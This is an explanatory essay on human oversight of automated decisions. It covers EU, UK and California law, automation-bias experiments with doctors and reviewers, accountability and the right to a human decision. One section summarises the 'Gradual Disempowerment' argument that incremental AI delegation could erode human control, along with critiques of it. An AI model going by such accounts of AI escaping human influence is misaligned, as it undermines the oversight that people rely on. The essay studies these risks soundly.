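The law does make it easier to prove in court that an employer violated these duties. Whoever sues has to show only that the employer used software to make the decision. The employer, which has the records, must then show that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. Under the GDPR, by contrast, Laux and Ruschemeier say that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a person really made a decision. But the civil penalty for violating these duties is only $500 per violation, so an employer that unlawfully dismissed 100 people might owe $50,000, plus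 any damages or legal costs a court awarded.

SB 947 requires employers to notify employees about the software only when they give them the decision, not in advance. Governor Newsom vetoed a bill in 2025 partly because it required employers to notify workers before using such systems, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026). SB 947 also protects only employees, which may exclude drivers and couriers who work as independent contractors.

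California's privacy regulator has written separate rules on automated decisions, which apply from 1 January 2027. SB 947 leaves them in force for employers that are subject to the state's privacy law. Under these rules, human involvement means that a reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Without such a reviewer, the business has to notify people before it uses the software for a significant decision, and usually has to let them opt out or appeal to a person.

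### What a signature changes

The laws protect different steps of a decision.

| Law | Before or during the choice | After the choice | What removes the duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Software may decide alone only under a contract, a law or explicit consent | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest | Meaningful human involvement, unless the decision draws strongly on a score |
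| UK Articles 22A–22D | Software may usually decide alone | Notice, human intervention, a chance to respond and a right to contest | Meaningful human involvement |
| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | A competent person must be able to oversee the system | Nothing in these articles | The provider's own finding that the system is not high-risk |
| SB 947 | Software may not decide alone, and a person must corroborate its output if the employer mainly relies on it | Written notice and a description of the employee's data | Less than primary reliance on the software |
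| California privacy rules | Notice, and usually a way to opt out | Information on request, and in some cases an appeal to a person | A reviewer who understands the output, analyses it and can change the decision |

None of these provisions gives the courier a say in what the bank's score predicts or where the bank sets its cut-off. Even a loan officer who reviews her file carefully may have no power to change either.

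Except for the AI Act, the laws also impose fewer duties once a person takes a large enough part in the decision. This is reasonable if that person actually makes the decision, but it gives companies a reason to add someone who barely reviews what the software decided. Suppose a bank's software refuses 10,000 applicants a year. An officer who spends one minute on each refusal needs about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. At 15 minutes each, she needs 2,500 hours, which is more than a full-time employee works in a year. Only the slower review is likely to be meaningful, but the bank can send the same signed letter after either.

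A courier who gets that letter can't tell how long the officer spent on her file. If she asks for a person to look at her case, the bank can reply that a person already has.

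## Can a human reviewer catch the system's mistakes?

If the bank hired enough officers to spend 15 minutes on every refusal, a court might well accept that as meaningful human involvement, but the officers could still miss many of the software's mistakes. Laws that require human review are generally based on the assumption that reviewers will find such mistakes.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) compared the assumption that human reviewers can catch a system's mistakes with research on how people use algorithms. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that staff can use their own discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

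Green argues that none of these approaches to human oversight protects people reliably. Restricting solely automated decisions encourages token human reviews. Letting people override the system helps only if they do it well, and most research suggests they don't. "Meaningful" human input is hard to achieve because people often rely too heavily on a system even after training and explicit instructions to check it.

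Green also argues that these policies make faulty systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it can't change any sentence. If it can, the court needed to ask whether the score was good enough to do so, and the judge's discretion doesn't answer that question.

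Some human reviewers do catch a system's mistakes. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The judges in Dane County also rejected many unnecessary recommendations for cash bail. Because the evidence is mixed, an agency has to find out whether its own reviewers can catch mistakes.

### A good system and a fairly careful reviewer

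A hypothetical benefits system decides 98 of every 100 cases correctly. A reviewer checks all 100, catches one of the two errors and wrongly reverses 3% of the correct decisions.

| | Per 100 cases | Per 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the system | 98 | 9,800 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | +1 | +100 |
| Correct decisions she reverses | −2.94 | −294 |
| Correct decisions after review | 96.06 | 9,606 |

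After the review, accuracy falls from 98% to about 96%, and the number of wrong decisions nearly doubles, from 200 to 394 in 10,000. The reviewer catches half the errors and leaves 97% of the correct decisions alone, but there are 49 correct decisions for every wrong one, so she reverses 294 correct decisions while fixing 100 errors. Even if she caught every error, reversing 3% of the correct decisions would still lower accuracy to about 97%. If she caught only half, she could reverse no more than one correct decision in 98 without lowering accuracy.

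Review could still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer corrects does about three times as much harm as each one she adds. This might be the case if, for example, each correction restores a family's food money, while each new mistake means a small overpayment.

### Why rare errors are hard to find

The reviewer sees only one error in every 50 files, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people labelling images missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. In one condition, 10% of the images contained the target, five times the error rate in the benefits system, and people still missed more than half of them.

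Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Combining several people's labels reduced mistakes in most conditions, but it didn't reduce misses in the 10% condition. If three people each miss 55% of the errors independently and then decide by majority vote, together they miss about 57%.

People also raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare, so the benefits reviewer might reverse fewer than 3% of the correct decisions, which would limit the errors she adds. But if she approves nearly everything, she has little effect on accuracy.

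Seeing a failure can make people more alert, though perhaps not for long. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people oversaw AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and some of the agents' work contained defects with no visible warning. Participants resolved 12 of 24 such defects when the defective task came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are too small to measure the effect precisely. Participants who missed a defect were often very confident, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this.

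### Experiments with wrong advice

A reviewer who starts from the system's answer may find it harder to see that it is wrong. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

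| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps overstate the harm done by wrong advice, because the right suggestions probably helped. Sánchez adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real clinical systems, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. But wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations lowered accuracy below its unaided level.

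An AI can also mislead by not flagging something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Working alone, the readers typically caught 71% of the cancers the AI missed, compared with 39% when they had the AI prompts. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors.

Results conflict on how much experience protects people from an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. In cases where the AI marked something harmless, inexperienced readers gave an "unremarkable" rating 63% of the time without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 63% of the time either way. Each group made only 30 such readings with the AI. The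 very experienced readers may have been unaffected because they could look directly at the marked vessel, while a BI-RADS rating sums up a whole examination. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check.

Training in how AI works did not prevent the problem in a randomised trial in Pakistan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three of the cases.

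Doctors who got the unaltered advice scored 84.9%, and those who got the flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That average includes three cases with no planted errors, so if the two groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. All the doctors had taken the course, so we can't tell from the trial whether it helped. Replacing the AI with a human adviser might not help. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

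Giving people the right to correct a system can make them more willing to use it without improving the results. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 students predicted other people's results in a maths test from short profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and were told that both were equally accurate on average. The students chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it.

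The adjustments did not improve accuracy. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the changes reduced it, but write in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs) that the loss was not statistically significant for the model's estimates. More worryingly, students were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors, and tended to change them less when they did. Students were also more confident in their predictions when they could make adjustments. The experiment fits Green's worry that the promise of human review makes people comfortable with a system without making it safer.

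### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two ways of following a system wrongly. In *weak* automation bias, a person doesn't look at available evidence that contradicts the system, while in *strong* automation bias, the person knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. A loan officer who never opens the courier's new delivery contract shows the weak kind. If she reads the contract, sees that it makes the score outdated and still refuses the loan because of the score, she shows the strong kind.

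In a 1992 simulation, an automated checklist recommended shutting down the wrong engine during a fire, although the cockpit instruments contradicted this advice. Three quarters of the pilots using it shut down the wrong engine, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. These figures alone don't show whether the pilots failed to check the instruments or checked them and trusted the computer more.

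The remedy may depend on whether the officer looked at the file. An officer who didn't look may need more time or a prompt to open it. One who looked and deferred to the score already has the facts, but may need to know when the score tends to be wrong, or that her manager will support her if she overrides it. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count an error as automation bias if the person had an unreasonable workload. An officer with sixty files may have had no chance to check.

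Jovchevski and colleagues see weak bias as a kind of negligence. They object to strong bias because the person gives up her own judgment, which she has a duty to use when the stakes are high. But most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study would have predicted better if they had overridden the score less. An organisation should therefore check its staff's record before telling them to trust their own judgment over the system's.

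### Blame without control

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb blame and protect the company or agency that chose the system.

Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after face-recognition software misidentified him. The three companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The chief said the software had not failed, although he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. They could have investigated more carefully, but they were not the ones who had chosen to use such inaccurate software.

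An operator with no real choice may not feel responsible either. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone that got into trouble ten times. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose how to respond. The screen always showed six actions, but for some participants a simulated AI left only four, two or one of them available. Everyone could also reject all the actions. In the last situation, every action led to a crash.

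People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who felt about equally responsible. People with one action also avoided more crashes in the first nine situations, because the AI always left them the right one. Cutting the options from six to two brought no clear gain in accuracy, so safety improved only when the person no longer had a meaningful choice.

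Participants with only one action felt less responsible, but they did not hold the software's developer more responsible in turn. The study measured only what participants felt, and most were novices who were not flying a real drone. Still, it suggests how a company could create a moral crumple zone. If the company gave an operator one good action and one useless one, she might feel responsible for the result even though she had no more real control than with a single action. Faas and colleagues argue that such pseudo-choices should not count as human oversight.

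### Judging the case before seeing the advice

One way to limit automation bias is to have people reach their own decision before they see the system's. Green cites experiments in which this improved how people used algorithms. Many systems show their assessment first. One is RisCanvi, which Catalonia uses to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Users see its assessment and then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. According to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

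A randomised trial found little benefit from having doctors judge a case before seeing an AI's analysis. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 American doctors on written cases. The doctors used a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and criticised both. They scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged the case first, and 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first. The 3-point gap could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

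The quality of the advice may explain the conflict. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so moving towards its answer usually helped. Judging first should matter most when the advice is wrong, but this trial wasn't designed to test that.

The doctors also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. To get two independent opinions, a hospital would have to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.

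### Explanations, warnings and comments

The evidence is mixed on whether a system's explanations make its mistakes easier to spot, as in principle they should. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites some studies in which explanations helped people rely on AI more appropriately, and many in which they made little difference or increased overreliance. One reason may be that explanations don't always accurately describe how the system reached its answer. Sánchez notes that many are approximations produced afterwards, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

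A warning about a particular answer may work better than an explanation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 doctors trained in AI, who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark. For these doctors, each answer came with a rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgment of three other kinds of language model. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true gain could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

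The trial is direct evidence for a remedy, but it can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. Errors planted by researchers may also be easier for other models to detect than mistakes that language models tend to share. If all three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor will see a green light beside a wrong answer.

An AI can also comment on a person's reasoning instead of recommending an answer. Reicherts and colleagues had 21 people choose investment funds with two assistants. One recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on them. The commenting assistant led to slightly better portfolios and fitted better with people's own thinking, but it took more effort and gave them fewer new ideas. Participants were evenly split over which they preferred. The courier might get more from an AI that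 finds a gap in her repayment plan than from one that tells her whether to borrow, though a study of 21 people is only preliminary evidence.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

If software selects the cases most likely to contain errors, reviewers no longer have to search for rare errors themselves. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In its main scenario, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect, 80% of its flags are correct, and reviewers fix 80% of the real errors it flags. For every 100 detectable errors, reviewers therefore check 100 flagged cases, 80 of which contain errors, and fix 64.

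Errors that the AI doesn't flag remain, including any types it can't detect. The simulation therefore also tests flagging combined with ordinary review, which can find errors in the unflagged cases.

| Share of detectable errors the AI flags | Jurisdictions that meet the target by reviewing flagged cases only | Jurisdictions that meet it by adding ordinary review |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 25 |
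| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Adding ordinary review to the weaker AI helps more jurisdictions than making the AI's detection perfect. These results depend on assumed success rates, and no agency tested them in this study. But they suggest that an agency should keep checking some cases that the software rates as safe. Similarly, in the Swedish mammography trial, a radiologist still read every scan that the software scored as low-risk.

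Some systems don't flag the cases that need human review. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) says that a welfare system should alert a person when, for example, someone's income records conflict with their declared income, but warns that many systems have no way to hand over such cases. A system can also produce a wrong result with no sign of uncertainty. Robodebt's averaging rule gave an exact figure for every debt, so sending only uncertain calculations to a caseworker would not have caught the underlying mistake.

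### Override logs and smaller caseloads

A log of overrides shows how often reviewers disagree with a system. Green recommends that agencies also use the log to check whether reviewers override the system more often for some racial groups. But the override rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are doing well. Sánchez proposes studying override rates as a safety indicator but says researchers still need to validate them.

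An agency could estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches by hiding test cases with known errors among her files. If she found 20 of 40, the estimate would be roughly half. The agency would also need to check a sample of her overrides to see how many correct decisions she had reversed. The test cases would make errors less rare, which might help her notice the real ones, but they would also give her more files to read.

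Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval for every override. This might prevent bad overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the system easier than disagreeing. Green lists this requirement among the measures that still need testing. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases would avoid favouring agreement.

The evidence for smaller caseloads is mostly indirect. Jovchevski and colleagues list workload and time pressure among the factors that affect automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants who found the hidden defects tended to spend longer on the task, but they may have taken longer because they had noticed something suspicious and stopped to investigate. Neither finding shows how many files a loan officer can review well in a day.

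Reviewing an AI system's output can be dull even when the workload is light. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, eight university tutors each reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. Over three months, they complained that the work was repetitive and that they couldn't see whether their feedback changed anything. A filter that let them choose which conversations to review made the work more interesting. But they still didn't know whether it mattered, and redesigning the screen couldn't solve that because nobody was showing them what their corrections changed.

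### Review by a separate body

Some faults can't be detected by reviewing one case at a time. Doctors who used Epic's first sepsis model couldn't tell from individual alerts how well it worked across the hospital. Sánchez reports that outside researchers examined 38,455 hospital stays and found that the model had missed two thirds of sepsis cases. This shows that a separate review can find faults that front-line staff can't, but not that anyone will fix them.

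Before an agency uses an algorithm for a decision, Green would require it to justify using one at all, with evidence that the algorithm is accurate and fair. The more a decision depends on individual circumstances and competing aims, the weaker the case for an algorithm. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show that the oversight works. It could start with inexpensive experiments on members of the public, then test the staff who would do the job, and keep monitoring them after the launch. By this standard, a benefits agency whose reviewers lowered accuracy from 98% to 96% could not present them as a safeguard against errors.

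The agency would then publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology. Requiring approval would put responsibility on the people who choose the system and make it harder for them to blame a caseworker later.

A separate body also needs the power to stop or change the system. In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, an external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help review it, but Ofqual asked for non-disclosure agreements and engaged little with the society.

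Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight also depends on people talking to each other. A caseworker may have to compare cases with colleagues to learn that an error is common, and a developer may never learn about it unless caseworkers or claimants can report it. Banks offers this as a theory, without a trial to show how much such contact improves decisions.

Green's proposal as a whole is also untested, and it could delay useful systems. If software would make fewer mistakes than the current caseworkers, the caseworkers' errors would harm some claimants while the agency gathered evidence and waited for approval. The agency could estimate that harm by testing the caseworkers on the same cases as the software.

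## Which decisions should a person still make?

If that test shows that the agency's software makes fewer mistakes than its caseworkers, the agency may still have good reasons to leave some decisions to people. Many governments have endorsed a right to have a person decide, and *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among them.

A right to a human decision can take three forms. People could appeal a machine's decision to a human reviewer, opt out of the machine from the start, or rely on a law that bars machines from certain decisions. An argument for one form may not support the others. For example, if an appeal can fully correct a mistake, there is less need for a ban.

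According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights*, a right to a human decision-maker is hard to connect to existing rights such as privacy or due process, so human rights law would have to create a new one. Supporters of the right therefore have to explain what a person adds when the machine is more accurate.

### Someone to explain and answer for a decision

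*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with two doctors from Plato's *Laws*. The doctor who treats slaves prescribes by trial and error, explains nothing and hurries to the next patient. The doctor who treats free citizens learns about the illness from the patient and his friends, teaches him about it, and prescribes nothing until the patient agrees. Many people would prefer the second doctor even if both cured the same number of patients.

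The legal scholar Eugene Volokh evaluates judges only by their results. As Tasioulas explains, Volokh would in principle let AI replace judges if its written judgments persuaded a panel of expert lawyers at least as well as those of human judges. Tasioulas replies that people can have reasons to care how a decision is made. For example, a woman choosing a husband has reason to make her own choice, even if her parents or a government data analyst would choose better. Governments publish laws in advance so that people can weigh them when deciding what to do. Tasioulas asks whether a judge that cannot weigh reasons can fully respect that ability in others.

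Tasioulas thinks a focus on results neglects whether a decision-maker can explain itself, answer for its decisions and have a reciprocal relationship with the people it judges. But he doesn't think this rules out AI judges in every context.

Someone is answerable for a decision if other people can make her justify it and hold her responsible. The courier can ask the loan officer for her reasons, dispute them and complain to her manager. A program can print reasons too, but nobody can reprimand it. The bank could still name an executive who answers for the program's refusals and has the power to change the program. On this argument, then, every decision needs a person who is responsible for it, but she need not have made it herself.

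Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, rejects each of the main arguments for such a right as a general justification. Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons. American police stop people in the street, and the Supreme Court declines to hear cases, typically without explaining why. Software does have reasons behind it, namely those its designers had for choosing its data and its aim. Respect for the people being judged may also be a reason to use software, since a welfare applicant may find it humiliating to have a powerful stranger examine her failings, especially one who is in a hurry or dislikes her.

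Some evidence supports the last point. In the Philippine hiring trial, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* that eBay buyers and sellers who use its fully automated tool for settling disputes are more inclined to return than customers who never have a dispute. But the state wasn't taking away these people's liberty or income.

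Huq's other points are weaker. Governments may owe people reasons even when they fail to give them. A designer's reasons explain why a rule exists, but they are no answer to a claimant who says the rule doesn't fit her case.

### Mercy and facts that nobody recorded

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, would keep people in some roles even if machines became better by every practical measure, because they think anyone who judges others should also be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts her neighbour could later face trial under the same law, but a program could not. They suggest that courts will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, add that this shared vulnerability encourages mercy, which they think nobody can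 automate even in principle.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* that role reversal matters because it serves other ends, which a system with AI judges might achieve differently. For example, legislators who could face an AI judge themselves would have a reason to keep the law humane. Huq objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right because officials are free to grant or refuse it. Legislators can also write some mercy into the rules. Tasioulas mentions sentencing guidelines that count an offender's repentance as grounds for leniency.

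Writing rules for facts that nobody foresaw is harder. Huq retells a story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil about Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after failing an automated background check. The check had flagged her by mistake, and the error was discovered only because one person took the trouble to look into it.

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, found signs of missing facts in 22,361 bail cases from Harris County, Texas. They fitted many simple rules to each magistrate's decisions, then picked out the decisions that none of the well-fitting rules could predict. These made up between 2% and 33% of a magistrate's cases. The researchers read the files for a sample of these cases, and every case involved an error in the data or forms, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate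 had mentioned but the data lacked. Better records could fix the first two problems, but somebody usually has to listen to the defendant to learn about the third. The study doesn't show whether these decisions turned out better than the rules would have.

### The victims of a worse decision-maker

In 2018 Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city gave in to pressure from the community, and the people who took over had a far lower success rate. In a hypothetical case where the share of digs that uncover a bad pipe falls from 70% to 20%, the city finds 200 bad pipes in 1,000 digs instead of 700, and the other 500 households have to wait.

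Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, finds it puzzling that lawmakers are most eager to require a human decision-maker where the stakes are highest, despite significant evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. High stakes make it more important that a decision is correct, as well as that someone is accountable for it.

People are also inconsistent. Tasioulas cites an example from *Noise*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein. When American officials assigned asylum applications to judges at random, one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. In Harris County, different magistrates ruled the same way in similar cases only about 55% of the time, though each magistrate was consistent with their own rulings about 76% of the time. A fixed program gives the same answer to the same file every time, but that answer can be wrong.

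In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines were no longer binding, which gave judges more freedom to depart from a simple formula. Huq reports that differences between judges then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and that some studies found racial disparities grew too. Tasioulas would add that discretion doesn't have to produce noise, because judges who depart from a rule reliably and for good reasons are responding to differences between cases.

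Discretion can also give officials power over people they treat well. If a caseworker can approve or refuse a claim as he likes, the claimant has to stay on his good side, even if he always approves her claims. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) argue in *Rule by Automation* that automating such decisions can make people freer and more equal by reducing domination and hierarchy. But this removes only the caseworker's power over the claimant, not that of whoever writes the rule.

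### A right to a well-made decision

Huq tentatively suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the software couldn't rely on flawed training data and would have to meet common industry standards. Courts would still need to work out what privacy, equality and due process require. Huq would keep people in charge when there is too little past data, nothing suitable to predict, or an ethical judgment to make.

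Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the reasons for a right to a human decision, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes in *The Right to a Human Decision* that it "has failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl wants the law to involve people before, after and above the loop instead of relying on a person in it. Adam-Prassl and Huq would therefore both pay more attention to how institutions design and supervise their systems. But Adam-Prassl also wants the law to give people ways to contest decisions, while Huq doubts that individual human reviews help.

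Huq's doubt is partly about who appeals. Some people with weak cases will try their luck, and whether someone appeals may depend more on wealth, education and social class than on whether the decision was wrong. To see how much this matters, consider the benefits reviewer who caught half of the software's errors but wrongly reversed 3% of its correct decisions. Suppose the software refuses 10,000 people, 200 of them wrongly.

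| Cases she reviews | Wrong refusals among them | Correct refusals among them | Mistakes she fixes | Mistakes she adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 | 100 | 294 |
| Appeals, if half of the wrongly refused and 5% of the others appeal | 100 | 490 | 50 | 15 |
| Appeals, if 5% of both groups appeal | 10 | 490 | 5 | 15 |

The same reviewer makes the decisions worse if she checks all of them, but improves them if she checks only appeals and most of those come from people who were wrongly refused. In this example, appeals do more good than harm once about 15% of wrongly refused people appeal. A clear letter, an explanation and help with the form can therefore improve accuracy, as well as being fair to the claimant.

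Huq also worries that correcting cases one at a time delays improvements to the whole system. That can happen, but Deanna Amato's challenge to a single Robodebt bill helped end the scheme.

### Many small delegations

An institution could choose correctly, for every decision, whether a person should make it, and still end up with an overall arrangement that nobody chose. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that even incremental AI development could erode human influence over society's main systems, and that this could end in an existential catastrophe. They think current trends and incentives could be enough to cause this, without a sudden breakthrough or a hostile AI.

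Suppose a benefits agency hands 15% of its remaining casework to software every year, always choosing the work that software does best. Each step saves money and reduces mistakes. After ten years, people do only about 20% of the original work. Few of the remaining staff have enough experience to notice a bad rule, and fewer people are left who could refuse an unlawful order from a minister. Tasioulas similarly worries that people in courts who no longer decide real cases may lose the ability to scrutinise the tools that do. Competition can add to the pressure to automate, because a bank that keeps its loan officers may have higher costs than a rival that doesn't.

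*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. There are other reasons to doubt these accounts. Courts and voters can intervene, and institutions can take work back if they still have people who know how to do it. Most people never had much control over banks or welfare agencies, and delegating a decision sometimes gives them more, as when a written cut-off replaces an officer's unwritten one. Nobody has shown how many delegations would be too many, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves call for more research and data.

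Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, lasted four years despite independent courts and regular elections. An agency can take precautions without accepting the most alarming forecasts. Every few years, it could review together all the decisions it has delegated to software. It could also have staff decide a random sample of cases without the software, which would keep them in practice and show whether the software was still doing better than they were.

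### Five questions and four roles

Five questions help to decide where people are needed:

1. **Can anyone check the outcome?** If a bank can later see who repaid, it can find out whether its officers or its software predict better. If nobody can tell whether a decision was right, a claim that the software is more accurate means little.
2. **Can anyone undo the harm?** If so, a person can hear an appeal afterwards. If not, she needs to act before the decision takes effect.
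3. **Do important facts go unrecorded?** If so, the person affected needs a way to tell someone who can act on them.
4. **Do people disagree about the aim?** If so, better predictions won't settle the matter, and someone accountable to the public should decide.
5. **Is there time for a real review?** If not, a signature adds little. The institution can hire more reviewers, send them fewer cases or make fewer decisions.

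Huq notes that requiring a person to be involved in a decision slows the state down, which can be good or bad. Huq thinks there might be an obligation to keep a human role in drone strikes if it led to fewer strikes without seriously harming the war effort.

The answers point to four roles, and a single system may need several of them.

| Role for people | Where it fits best | Example |
|---|---|---|
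| Deciding each case | Hard-to-undo harm, unrecorded facts or disputed values, and few enough cases to consider properly | Taking a child into care |
| Deciding exceptions | Mostly routine cases, with a reliable way to spot the others | A borrower with a new contract |
| Hearing appeals | Harm that a quick reversal can mostly repair, and people who know they have been refused | A rejected rental application |
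| Setting aims and auditing | Every system | Choosing a cut-off and testing its effects |

The answers to these questions can conflict. Doctors can't undo blindness, which seems to be a reason for a person to decide every case. But software may catch disease in people who would never have seen a specialist.

### An eye test without a specialist

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Sánchez reports a trial in which software tested 900 people with diabetes for this damage, without a specialist checking its results on the spot. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, meeting the targets set in advance for the FDA, the American regulator.

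Suppose 100 out of 1,000 patients have the disease. The software would find about 87 of them and miss 13, and would also flag about 84 healthy people. A specialist would then need to see about 171 people instead of 1,000, and about half of those 171 would have the disease.

Screening eye images for disease suits automation because a specialist can check the result by examining the same eyes, most of the relevant facts are in the images, and hardly anyone disputes the aim. A person still has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each case found, weighing unnecessary appointments against the risk that a patient whose disease is missed loses her sight.

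An appeal won't protect the 13 people the software misses, because a patient who gets a clear result has no reason to object. Testing them again next year would find about 11 of the 13 if the misses were due to chance, but if something about their eyes causes the errors, the software may miss them every year. Specialists should therefore examine a random sample of the patients it clears. Only about 1.6% of those patients would have the disease, so a sample of 100 would usually contain one or two cases. The clinic would need to check about a thousand patients to tell reliably whether the software had started missing twice as many cases.

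Whether a specialist, rather than the software, should examine everyone depends on who would get an appointment. If only 60 of the 100 people with the disease would see a specialist, even a perfect one would find only 60 cases, compared with the software's 87. With the software, people would have a smaller part in each diagnosis, but more patients could decide about treatment while it could still help.

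### Acne prescriptions without a visit

Doctors can also hand over a decision in stages. Suppose a state runs a pilot in which an AI issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

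The physician therefore goes from deciding each case to auditing. The short list makes this safer, because a patient whose skin reacts badly to a cream can usually stop using it, and doctors can see whether her acne improves. The AI may still miss something that a doctor would have noticed in person, such as a rash that isn't acne.

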